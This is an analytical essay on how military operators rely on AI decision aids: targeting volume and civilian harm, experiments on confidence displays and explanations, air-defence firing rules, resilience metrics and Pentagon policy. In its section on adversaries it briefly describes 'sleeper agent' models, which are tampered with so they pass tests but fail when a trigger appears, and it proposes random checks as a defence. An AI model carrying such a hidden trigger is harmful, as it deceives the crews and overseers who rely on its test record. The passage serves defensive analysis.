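Even an aid that made no mistakes could lead to more civilian deaths. Shereshevsky and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that accurate target production can erode restraint. Under the law of war, commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage, but this test doesn't limit the total harm across attacks. When analysts could find only 100 targets a year, their slowness limited the total. At 50 a day, the pace in Shereshevsky's example described earlier, a year's list has 18,250 targets. If each lawful strike kills one bystander on average, a force that strikes them all kills 18,250 bystanders instead of 100. To keep the total at about 100, the average would have to fall to one death per 180 strikes.

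A longer target list could save lives, because a force does not have to strike everything it finds. A commander with 1,000 valid targets can choose the 100 with the fewest civilians nearby. An aid that better distinguishes fighters from civilians would also reduce the harm from each strike.

The time AI saves could also be spent on checking. Sankar argues that AI makes safety checks more consistent, and says that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. If an armed force spent 1% of the saving on review, it would have about 40 more hours for it. Sankar has a commercial interest in the software, and neither this figure nor the claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 comes with an error rate. Still, the argument is sound, though limited. Palantir has since added a function to Maven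 that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies.

Armed forces may not spend the time this way. Before the Iran war, Central Command saved hours on its target lists but had one person left on its civilian-harm team.

An older case shows how better detection can simply add targets. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Shabibi (2026) writes in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but its output was not evidence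 of who was inside.

Somalia offers a rough test over a longer period. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The monitoring group Airwars counts alleged US strikes and the minimum number of civilians they killed, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives its figures for the two years on either side:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
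|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more frequent strikes, which fits the worry about volume, and 19 reflect deadlier ones. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could easily be chance with so few strikes.

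Neither change can be attributed to Maven, because shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair, but these figures can't show that it increased harm either. That would require knowing which strikes Maven contributed to, which the Pentagon keeps secret.

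## What brings use closer to what the aid deserves: interface, training and procedure

An armed force can try to improve how operators use an aid by changing its display, the training, or the rules for acting on its advice. Any of these changes can make operators accept more correct advice, reject more wrong advice, or do one at the expense of the other.

### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

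The simplest measure is to tell operators how often the aid is right. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian experiments on an aid for infantry. A device on a soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. Without a reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

In one of these experiments, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability, but relied on it appropriately when the researchers told them the true figure. To judge this, the researchers calculated how ready to shoot an ideal participant would be, given the share of enemies and the payoffs, and compared real participants with that ideal. This comparison detects both underuse and overuse, and telling people the aid's true reliability should help reduce both.

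The form of the display also mattered. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) found that participants told friend from enemy better when a symbol broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

Reading such a symbol takes almost no time, but someone has to keep the figure up to date. A figure from peacetime tests would have misled the crew of *Gettysburg*, whose identification equipment was failing several times a day.

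Operators also need to know which way an aid tends to err. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports a trial in which 28 soldiers searched a virtual scene with software that highlighted human figures. The highlights helped them find people, especially at night. In some conditions the software was more likely to highlight enemies than friends, so a highlight was some evidence that the figure was hostile. The soldiers took this into account, but less than they should have.

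Disclosing the bias seems to strengthen the adjustment. Justin Hollands, one of the Canadian researchers, told Motherboard (*Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*) that participants who knew of a bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. That helps on average if the stated bias is correct, but it also makes soldiers quicker to shoot when the software occasionally highlights a friend.

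A single percentage can leave out why the aid is uncertain. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that an aid should convey ambiguity and ignorance as well as uncertainty. A track might show as 50% hostile because two good sensors give conflicting readings, or because no sensor has provided any information about it. In the first case the operator should find out which sensor is wrong, and in the second the operator needs another source.

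### Confidence ratings and graded alarms

An aid's average accuracy also doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones, so some designers show the aid's confidence in each recommendation. Tatasciore et al. (2024) tested this in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, one of several Australian experiments on controlling uncrewed vehicles. For each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers had told them that these meant 90% and 60%.

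The ratings made no difference to overall accuracy. The students did use them, but mostly by becoming more or less willing to agree.

| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 74% |
| Students' overall accuracy (calculated) | 88% | 82% |
| Accuracy from always accepting | 90% | 60% |

The last two rows suggest a better way to use the ratings. Students would have done slightly better by accepting all the highly confident advice than by scrutinising it, but scrutinising the other half raised their accuracy from 60% to 82%. An operator who accepted the highly confident advice at once and scrutinised only the rest would make about as few errors overall and finish sooner. This holds only if wrongly accepting advice is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Where a wrong acceptance kills people, 90% accuracy on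 the highly confident advice may not be good enough.

Earlier trials of confidence displays had mixed results, and Tatasciore et al. offer two explanations. In a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft, displaying the aid's confidence reduced automation bias. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all such advice, and some did. Graded alarms, which might read "possible threat" or "threat" instead of just "threat", have also worked better than simple ones, but in experiments where people had a second task. People with only one task can examine every case, so they gain less from a cue about where to look. An air-defence crew in a raid is more like the participants with a second task, so graded alarms are promising there.

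### When explanations help

In the same experiment, explanations reduced underuse but did not reduce overuse. The display showed how the aid weighted each factor in every mission. In half of the missions, it also showed which conditions the aid had considered, such as rain on the route, and the scores it had calculated.

| | Brief display | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
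| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The full explanation contained the evidence needed to catch the aid's mistakes. For example, if the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Students still caught no more of the wrong recommendations than they did with the brief display, but their overall accuracy rose from about 83% to 87% because they rejected good advice less often. They had been right 83% of the time in practice missions without the aid, so the aid with the brief display may have saved them time without making them more accurate.

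An earlier trial from this line of research, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, helps explain why. The researchers told participants how reliable the aid would be in each block of missions. Explanations helped them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when it was high. People seem to look for errors in an explanation only when they already expect some. Otherwise, a detailed explanation may reassure them. In one 2021 experiment that Tatasciore et al. cite, a detailed explanation made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

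The benefit is also less consistent than the 2024 result suggests. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found no gain in accuracy from fuller explanations in two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students, though the group's pooled results to date still showed a gain. Letting students decide when to see the full explanation did not help either. They asked for it on about four missions in ten, and no more often when the mission was labelled high-risk.

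Explanations can burden busy military operators. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once while software offered to take some over. Showing the aviators what the software was doing, and why, increased their workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays, with explanations on request. But the Australian results suggest that operators may not ask for explanations when they most need them, so it seems better for the software to show the evidence automatically in conditions where it is known to fail.

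Access to source data can reveal errors in an aid's inputs that its explanations cannot. An explanation built from those inputs will look sound even if they are wrong, as they were for the school at Minab. If the first screen showed the date and origin of each record, officers could see in a few seconds which records are old. Opening the images themselves takes minutes, so officers need a reason to do it.

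### Training for the aid's failures

Teaching people how an aid works can correct underuse. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 72 students steered a ship away from collisions with an aid that was right about which way to turn 87.5% of the time. Students in an earlier study had followed a similar aid 71% of the time, but far less often when it told them to break a navigation rule they had just learned, and they passed closer to the other ship as a result. In the 2025 study, the aid took that rule into account and the instructions told students so. These students followed its advice more often and steered more safely. Since the researchers changed both the aid and the instructions, the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

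Correcting overuse requires operators to know when the aid fails. Suppose faulty identification equipment affects one track in 20, and the aid misidentifies 20% of those tracks and 1% of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 2%. An operator who knows only this figure has no reason to check one track more than another. If operators also know that errors are more common when the equipment is faulty, they can check just the 50 affected tracks in every 1,000, which contain about half of the aid's errors. At 15 seconds per track, this takes 12.5 minutes, while checking all 1,000 would take more than four hours.

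Simulators can let operators experience failures they would rarely see with a good aid. If an aid mislabels one track in 1,000, an operator who handles 500 a month will meet an error about every two months. One session with 20 staged errors provides over three years' worth. But if the aid fails on every fifth track in training, operators could come to think it is much worse than it is. Instructors should therefore give the true error rate and focus on the circumstances of each failure. General warnings also risk making operators doubt everything.

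Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, argue that operators should study their own habits too, such as taking more risks with equipment they think is safe. They also want forces to monitor both operators and software, and to introduce new systems in stages. They draw on driving and aviation, and report no trial of such training. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, say that training must counter false expectations under stress. Expectations may matter, since in an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists made slightly more false identifications of enemies after reading of a general threat.

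Operators need manual skill to work without the aid when it fails and to recognise its mistakes when it is running. If identifying a track takes 40 seconds by hand and 20 with the aid, doing one in ten by hand for practice raises the average to 22 seconds. That small delay is acceptable on a quiet day but not during a raid.

The evidence that military training improves calibration is weak. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but without a group of untrained cadets, nobody can tell whether training was the cause. The retraining of Patriot crews had no comparison group either, and the crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

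### Checks that stay useful

A force can require operators to record their own judgement before they see the aid's. This keeps the two judgements independent, and reviewers can later use the record to check whether the aid corrected the operator or misled them. But the aid then saves no time, and comparing the two answers takes extra time. In the earlier missile example, the operator had 65 seconds to decide. A manual judgement would take 40 seconds and comparing it with the aid's another 20, leaving five. Recording a judgement first may also increase underuse, because people can be reluctant to change an answer they have committed to.

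In the aircraft-recognition surveys, everyone answered before seeing the aid's advice, so the results can't show whether answering first helps. It did not eliminate overuse, since some people still switched to wrong advice. A sensible compromise is to hide the aid's answer on a small random sample of tracks when the crew has time.

A second source is most valuable before an irreversible act. Arming a decoy launcher or calling a pilot needs no confirmation, but firing does if the check could change the decision. The check takes perhaps 15 seconds in air defence and several minutes when the target is a building. It reduces overuse, but adds to underuse if operators must wait for it when they should fire whatever it shows. Another officer reading the same database entry, as at Minab, doesn't count as a second source.

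Labels on AI-made reports could have warned the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship. A useful label would list the steps software performed, the sources it used and who had checked them, and would take a minute or two to write. An "AI-generated" stamp alone is worse because it could lead officers to discount good reports, and it will mean little once most reports carry it. Israeli personnel were warier of an aid than of human officers until they saw more detail, which suggests that listing the sources matters more than the stamp.

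All of these checks become less useful if they apply to every proposal. Suppose a check takes two minutes and exposes any error. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, a reviewer spends 200 minutes for each error found. If the force reserves the check for a group in which one proposal in five is wrong, the reviewer spends ten minutes for each error. Tatasciore et al. describe theories in which people give information more attention when they expect it to be more useful. These theories imply that a reviewer who has opened 80 files in a row without finding an error would skim the next one, and the signature would not show that the review was hurried.

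Reminders to be careful probably won't solve this. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), another of the Australian experiments, the software told participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate, but their use of the aid did not become more accurate. Planting known errors among target proposals is more promising, because it gives reviewers something to find. If 1% of proposals are wrong and the force adds enough false ones to make up 4% of the queue, about one check in 20 will find an error, for roughly 4% more work. Someone must remove the planted targets before anyone can strike them, so this suits planning and simulators but not a live missile console.

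### Changing how much the software does

Adaptive automation shifts work between the operator and the software as conditions change. In the Army experiment, software estimated each aviator's workload and triggered the change. In some sessions it took over a task by itself, and in others the aviator decided. Those who decided understood the situation better after the change and spent less time watching tasks the software had taken over.

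Vogl and colleagues plausibly interpret less watching as better-calibrated trust, but a complacent operator also watches less, and only failures of the automation could show the difference. The finding on understanding is stronger evidence for letting operators choose. But a crew under missile attack may have no time to consent to each change, so it needs to agree beforehand on a rule for making them. That rule should depend on the threat as well as workload, because a crew can be busy with harmless tracks.

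### One crew on patrol and in a raid

The air-defence aid from the earlier examples flags 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of others. The crew can also make an independent check that confirms 90% of hostile tracks and 10% of others. Given the share of all tracks that are hostile, Bayes' rule and the cost threshold determine how the crew should respond to an alarm.

| What to do with an alarm | Hostile share, if both errors are equally bad | Hostile share, if a false engagement is ten times worse |
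|---|---|---|
| Hold fire unless a second check also confirms it | Below 0.2% | Below 2.3% |
| Fire only if one check confirms it | 0.2% to 2% | 2.3% to 17% |
| Check if there is time; otherwise fire | 2% to 16% | 17% to 65% |
| Fire without checking | Above 16% | Above 65% |

The right-hand column is for sectors where an airliner may be present. On the quiet patrol, 1% of tracks are hostile, so the crew should fire only on confirmed alarms, preferably with two confirmations near an air route. In the raid, 20% are hostile, so the crew should fire at once in a sector with no friendly or civilian aircraft, but should still seek confirmation first near an air route if it can.

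| | Quiet patrol | Raid |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Semi-automatic everywhere | Automatic only for missile-like tracks in sectors known to be clear; semi-automatic elsewhere |
| Checks | One for every alarm, two near air routes | None in clear sectors, one elsewhere if time allows |
| Authority to fire | Captain | Watch officer, within limits the captain has set |
| Display | Alarm with the evidence behind it | Ranked threats with graded confidence |
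| Practice | One track in 20 judged by hand first | None |

On patrol, checking the alarms takes seven minutes per 1,000 tracks, and the manual practice adds about 33 minutes. Checking all the alarms in the raid takes 52 minutes. If a quarter of them are in sectors where other aircraft may be flying, checking only those takes 13 minutes.

The crew also needs a rule for changing from one set of settings to the other. The aid flags about one track in six when the hostile share reaches 16%, so that flag rate is a reasonable trigger. A software fault or decoys could produce the same count, so the captain should also need evidence from outside the aid, such as another ship's radar or a missile someone has seen. The first missile of a raid will arrive before either condition holds, so the watch officer needs standing permission to fire in self-defence at a track that behaves like a missile and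 will hit before a check can finish.

Leaving the raid settings should be easier than entering them. The settings could lapse after ten minutes unless the captain renews them, and end at once if the identification equipment fails or friendly aircraft enter a clear sector. Both of those warnings applied when *Gettysburg* fired on its own side's jets after hours of defending against real attacks. Every operator should hear each change announced aloud and acknowledge it, in words that cannot also mean "fire". The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such protection when they were ordered to bring launchers to ready.

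The aid's error rates can change, so the crew should treat 16% as a rough guide and revise it when tests or combat show that the aid has become worse.

### What military trials have covered

Few of these measures have had a proper test with the people who would use them.

| Measure | Evidence from military personnel |
|---|---|
| Explanations on the display | 24 US Army aviators; workload rose |
| Letting operators choose when software takes over | The same 24 aviators; understanding improved |
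| Disclosing an aid's bias | 28 soldiers used a biased aid and adjusted too little; Motherboard reports that disclosure strengthened the adjustment |
| More detail about the source of a proposal | Israeli personnel; the gap between aid and human officers closed |
| Judging before seeing the advice | West Point cadets did so, with no comparison group |
| Practising with failures | Patriot crews did so, with no comparison group |

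Confidence ratings have mostly been tested on students and on pilots dealing with icing. There appears to be no comparable trial of labels on AI-generated reports, or of crews that change firing mode with the threat. A navy could test changing modes in a simulator by giving crews the same patrol and raid under fixed or changing settings, with a few airliners and equipment faults included. It would count both the missiles that get through and the aircraft wrongly shot down.

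## Resilience as calibrated use: definition, measurement and objections

One way to test how well a crew uses its aid is to check whether the crew's use changes when the aid gets better or worse. This is a better test than counting how often the crew uses the aid, because the right amount differs between a quiet patrol and a raid. It could also define resilience, though the word usually means something broader.

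### What resilience engineers mean

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others founded in the 2000s. It studies how people keep dangerous work going when conditions depart from the plan. Hollnagel lists four abilities that a resilient organisation needs: anticipating threats, monitoring for signs of trouble, responding to trouble and learning from it. An air-defence unit might consider before it deploys how an enemy could jam its radar, watch for jamming on patrol, switch to another sensor if jamming starts and change its drills afterwards.

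Woods also distinguishes robustness, the capacity to cope with disturbances that were planned for, from "graceful extensibility", the capacity to adapt to those that were not. A crew that has rehearsed a drill for jamming is robust against it, but needs graceful extensibility when the enemy does something that no drill covers. The National Academies, drawing on both researchers, want developers to test human-AI teams in situations beyond what the AI can handle. They warn that such situations are rare and hard to foresee because they often involve subtle interactions between parts of the system.

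Under a narrower definition, a team is resilient if, as conditions change, it relies on the aid more when the aid works well and less when it works badly, and takes it up again when it recovers. This is much easier to test than a general capacity to stretch. The definition covers responding and much of monitoring, but leaves out anticipating and most learning. For example, a captain who expects jamming and arranges beforehand to receive another ship's radar picture makes the crew more resilient without changing how it relies on the aid.

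### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures compare the aid's advice with the person's final decision, so they credit the aid for right answers that the person would have reached anyway. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments they reviewed used this approach. Another ten used a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both measures in the pair require people to record a judgement before they see the advice.

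- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopts the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the aid was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the aid was wrong.

Suppose an operator starts with the wrong answer on 40 tracks that the aid identifies correctly, and switches to the aid's answer on 30 of them. The operator's relative AI reliance is 75%. If the operator starts with the right answer on 20 tracks that the aid gets wrong, and keeps it on 12, relative self-reliance is 60%.

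The two figures need to be read together. An operator who always follows the aid scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. When there are only two possible answers, an operator who follows good and bad advice equally often will get figures that add up to about 100%. The operator in the example has a total of 135%, and so has some ability to tell good advice from bad. The West Point cadets would score about 50% and 90%, by the rough estimates given earlier.

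Measuring resilience also requires recording how far performance falls when the aid fails and how long it takes to recover. The National Academies mention "out-of-the-loop recovery time", the time people need to take over from automation they have not been following closely. They also describe a method that tracks how people and machines interact before, during and after a disruption in a simulator. But in 2022 they judged that measures of resilience were still at an early stage.

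Research on reliance has done little to fill this gap. Raees and Papangelis report that most experiments treat each decision as a one-off, and that few examine what people do when a system's performance changes over time. The narrower definition concerns how people respond to such changes, so it relies on measures that researchers have mostly used in other situations.

### An aid that the enemy sometimes jams

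Suppose an aid identifies 90% of tracks correctly on normal days and 60% when the enemy jams it, which happens one day in five. People working alone are right 75% of the time on any day. One crew, which notices jamming imperfectly, stops using the aid in 80% of jammed cases and in 10% of normal ones.

| Share of tracks identified correctly | Normal days | Jammed days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
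| Never use the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always follow it | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Switch imperfectly | 88.5% | 72% | 85.2% |
| Switch perfectly | 90% | 75% | 87% |

On average, the crew that switches imperfectly does only slightly better than one that always follows the aid. On a jammed day with 1,000 tracks, it makes 120 fewer errors, but on a normal day it makes 15 more. The average advantage is small because jammed days are rare.

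The averages also assume that every day brings the same number of tracks, but an enemy is more likely to jam the radar during an attack, when there are likely to be more tracks. If jammed days bring five times as many tracks, a crew that always follows the aid is right 73% of the time, which is worse than having no aid, while the switching crew is right 79% of the time.

General suspicion of the aid does not produce the same benefit. If the crew dropped the aid in 20% of normal cases instead of 10%, the crew's average would fall back to 84%, because it would lose as much over the four normal days as it gained on the jammed day.

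The fall in performance can mislead too. It is 30 points for the crew that always follows the aid, 16.5 for the crew that switches and zero for the crew that never uses it. The crew that never uses the aid is therefore the most resilient if testers look only at the fall, although it does much worse than the switching crew on normal days and only slightly better on jammed ones. Testers need to report the level of performance along with the fall.

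Recovery time matters because crews that behave very differently can produce the same 72%. One crew might follow the aid in a fifth of jammed cases, scattered through the day, while another might take almost five hours to notice the jamming and then ignore the aid completely. The second crew works at 60% during those first hours, which may be when the missiles arrive. Recovery also includes returning to the aid once it works again. A crew that took almost ten hours to do so after each jammed day would be ignoring the aid in 10% of normal cases.

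Crews could look for jamming by watching how often they disagree with the aid. If the crew's errors are independent of the aid's, the two will disagree on 30% of tracks normally and 45% under jamming. But telling those rates apart with a 5% risk of error either way takes about 110 tracks, and judging that many by hand, at 40 seconds each, takes over an hour. Crews can notice a direct sign of jamming, such as noise on the radar or a failed self-test, far more quickly, which is one reason to display it prominently.

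Schemmer's measures also need separate figures for each condition. In this example, the switching crew scores 90% for AI reliance and 10% for self-reliance on normal days, and 20% and 80% on jammed days. Each pair adds up to 100% because the crew can't tell which individual labels are wrong, only which days to doubt the aid. Pooling all the days gives 80% and 45%, which add up to more than 100% and would wrongly suggest that the crew can tell which labels are wrong.

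### What the Pentagon counts

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January sets different measures. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tells officials to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables" and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact".

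Ranking the crews in the jamming example by usage would put them in the wrong order. The crew that always follows the aid uses it in 100% of cases, the crew that switches perfectly in 80%, and the crew that switches imperfectly in 76%. A measure of mission impact could rank them correctly if it counted misidentifications, with a separate count for those under jamming. The strategy leaves the choice of measures to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

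Still, the example supports fast adoption more than calibration. Introducing the aid raises average accuracy from 75% to 84% even if the crew follows it blindly, and perfect switching adds only three more points. A force that kept the aid in testing for a year to improve calibration would lose nine points that year to gain at most three later. Blind use is more accurate than no use as long as jamming affects fewer than half of all tracks. Crews also learn how an aid fails partly by using it. Enemies are adopting AI too, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) argues for speed on that basis.

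However, this argument assumes that the 90% and 60% figures are known. If the aid is right only 70% of the time in the field, a crew that adopts it quickly and follows it does five points worse than before. A force learns such figures through testing, but the strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in January that the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks". That could simply mean faster testing, and the strategy calls for constant field experiments with feedback in days. But Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, warn that competitive pressure can reduce an institution's tolerance for thorough evaluation.

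Frequent updates can also make it harder for operators to learn how an aid fails. In an earlier example, an operator using a very accurate aid saw one error about every two months. If a new model arrives every few months, it may replace the old one before the operator has learned the old one's failures. The National Academies recommend that users test each update before release, at least when the update changes how they interact with the system.

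A force must keep measuring an aid's performance after deployment, or it won't know when that performance has fallen from 90% to 60%. The National Academies found in 2022 that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking whether an AI's performance had drifted as conditions changed. Four years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps to teach the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers may partly reflect that nobody had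 planned the monitoring yet.

The Pentagon has set a better standard for its counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order requiring commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The order also counts delivery of equipment as a success only if operators have the training, staff and permissions to use it lawfully and safely. This standard treats both slowness and misuse as failures, which an adoption rate can't do.

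### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. According to FAS, the original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that picks and attacks its own targets after a person has switched it on. The Pentagon wrote the directive to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, and it lists human error and poor interaction between people and machines among the possible causes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the January 2023 version was the first major update and created a working group to support senior officials' reviews of such weapons.

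The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. The policy therefore applies to a missile that picks its own target but not to software that picks a target for a person to approve. They argue that this gap rests on a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact, when it has already shaped the options the person sees.

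Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to name one accountable person for each engagement and to require careful human review of every AI-generated target at every stage. The first proposal would make it easier to identify who accepted an error. The second would divide reviewers' time among all targets instead of concentrating it on the doubtful ones.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The declaration expressly covers decision-support systems, and endorsing states agree to test military AI throughout its life, train personnel to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not legally binding, sets no measure of success and does not mention underuse.

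American policy has been changing since then. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised without announcement in April 2026. The new text warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", so it does address decision aids. But it also describes a future role for AI in starting actions while people monitor them, which would move targeting closer to Patriot's automatic mode. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not include any.

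In the June memorandum, the president ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued one. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI in national security. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The jammed aid fails by that definition whatever its crew does, and a test of the aid alone would miss the difference between a crew that notices the failure and one that doesn't.

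Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask what would limit the risks if a hurried revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, that the House version left more to the Pentagon, and that neither was certain to become law.

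### When nobody learns the truth

All of these measures require someone to know the right answer, and after an air strike there may be nobody left who can give it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration itself assumes that someone can judge whether advice was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same and that the question is settled. These assumptions hold in "small-world" problems, where people can list the options and outcomes, but may not hold in "large-world" problems, where people may not know all their options or even what they want to achieve.

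Identifying a radar track is close to a small-world problem, since the aircraft is either hostile or not, and someone can often find out later. Deciding whether to continue a bombing campaign is a large-world problem. An officer could accept every correct target and reject every wrong one in a campaign that only prolongs the war. The standard can also shift. For example, a commander who receives 50 targets a day may come to regard 50 strikes as a normal day's work.

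Benk and Sokol argue that better mathematics alone would not solve the problems with calibration. A 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues defines reliance through statistical decision theory, but Benk and Sokol say such a framework works only after someone has fixed the options and the value of each outcome. The firing threshold described earlier has the same limitation. This limitation is a good reason not to score a commander's choice between two war plans as calibrated or uncalibrated. It is a weaker objection to scoring identifications, and Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems.

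Even there, hidden errors can distort the comparison. If crews discover only half of the jammed aid's mistakes, it will appear to be right 80% of the time, compared with the crew's own 75%, and a crew that trusted these records would keep following the aid. The distortion shrinks if the crew's own mistakes are equally hard to discover, but people may well notice a colleague's error more easily than one in a database.

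A partial remedy is to have a separate team investigate a random sample of identifications. If the team finds 10 errors in 100, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a normal aid from a jammed one, but too wide to choose between two good ones.

### An enemy who knows what the crew trusts

In the example, jamming occurs on random days, but a real enemy can choose when to jam. If the crew stops using the aid whenever noise appears on the radar, the enemy can transmit noise that doesn't degrade the aid. The crew's accuracy then drops from 90% to 75%, and the crew takes twice as long on each track.

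An adversary can also do the opposite and corrupt the aid without any visible sign. The National Academies cite a case in which a little tape on a speed-limit sign led a Tesla to read 35 mph as 85. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but fail when a particular trigger appears. Such a model would work well for months, giving a crew good reason to trust it. A well-calibrated crew would therefore rely on it more than a suspicious crew would, and would lose more when it failed.

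Checking some tracks at random helps a crew detect deception. Suppose the crew judges a random 10% of tracks by hand, whatever the aid's record. If the enemy disguises 20 missiles in a way that fools the aid but not people, there is a 79% chance that the crew will correctly identify at least one and realise that something is wrong. With a single disguised missile, the chance is under 8%. Random checks therefore protect a crew much better against a repeated trick than against a first strike. To guard against a first strike, the crew needs a second sensor that the same trick doesn't fool.

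### Errors that the person and the aid share

Schemmer's two measures count only cases in which the person's first judgement and the aid's advice differ, so they leave out cases in which both are wrong from the start. The strike on the school at Minab was probably such a case, since the reviewers and Maven drew on the same outdated record. A targeting cell could score 100% on both measures and still approve that strike. Cabitza and colleagues' rival measures do count shared errors, but only two of the 22 experiments used them.

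These measures also fail to detect bad orders. If a commander allows 20 seconds per target, officers will abandon most of their correct judgements when the aid's advice is wrong, and their low scores will look like a personal failing.

For these reasons, calibrated use can be only one part of resilience. The larger socio-technical system also has to correct its data and orders, so resilience has to include the learning that the narrower definition left out. A force could measure this, for example, by counting the days between someone noticing a wrong record and the correction reaching everyone who uses it. At Minab, the correction had still not arrived after more than six years. The National Academies recommend a repository where users report unexpected behaviour by AI systems, which would help only if someone had the authority and staff to act on the reports.

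### When there is nothing to calibrate

Switching between the aid and the alternative helps only if the aid is better in some conditions and worse in others. If the aid were right 70% of the time on normal days and 60% under jamming, the crew should never use it. If it were right 95% and 85% of the time, the crew should always follow it. In both cases a fixed rule does as well as the most attentive operator and takes less effort.

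People may also be too slow. The 75% figure applies only if the crew has the 40 seconds it needs to judge a track by hand. If a missile leaves it only 20, and hurried judgements are right 55% of the time, the crew should follow even the jammed aid, which will be wrong in 40% of cases. Hawley's doubts about human supervision come from situations like this. A sensor that resists jamming or earlier detection would help, as would keeping friendly aircraft out of the area so that a mistaken shot hits none of them.

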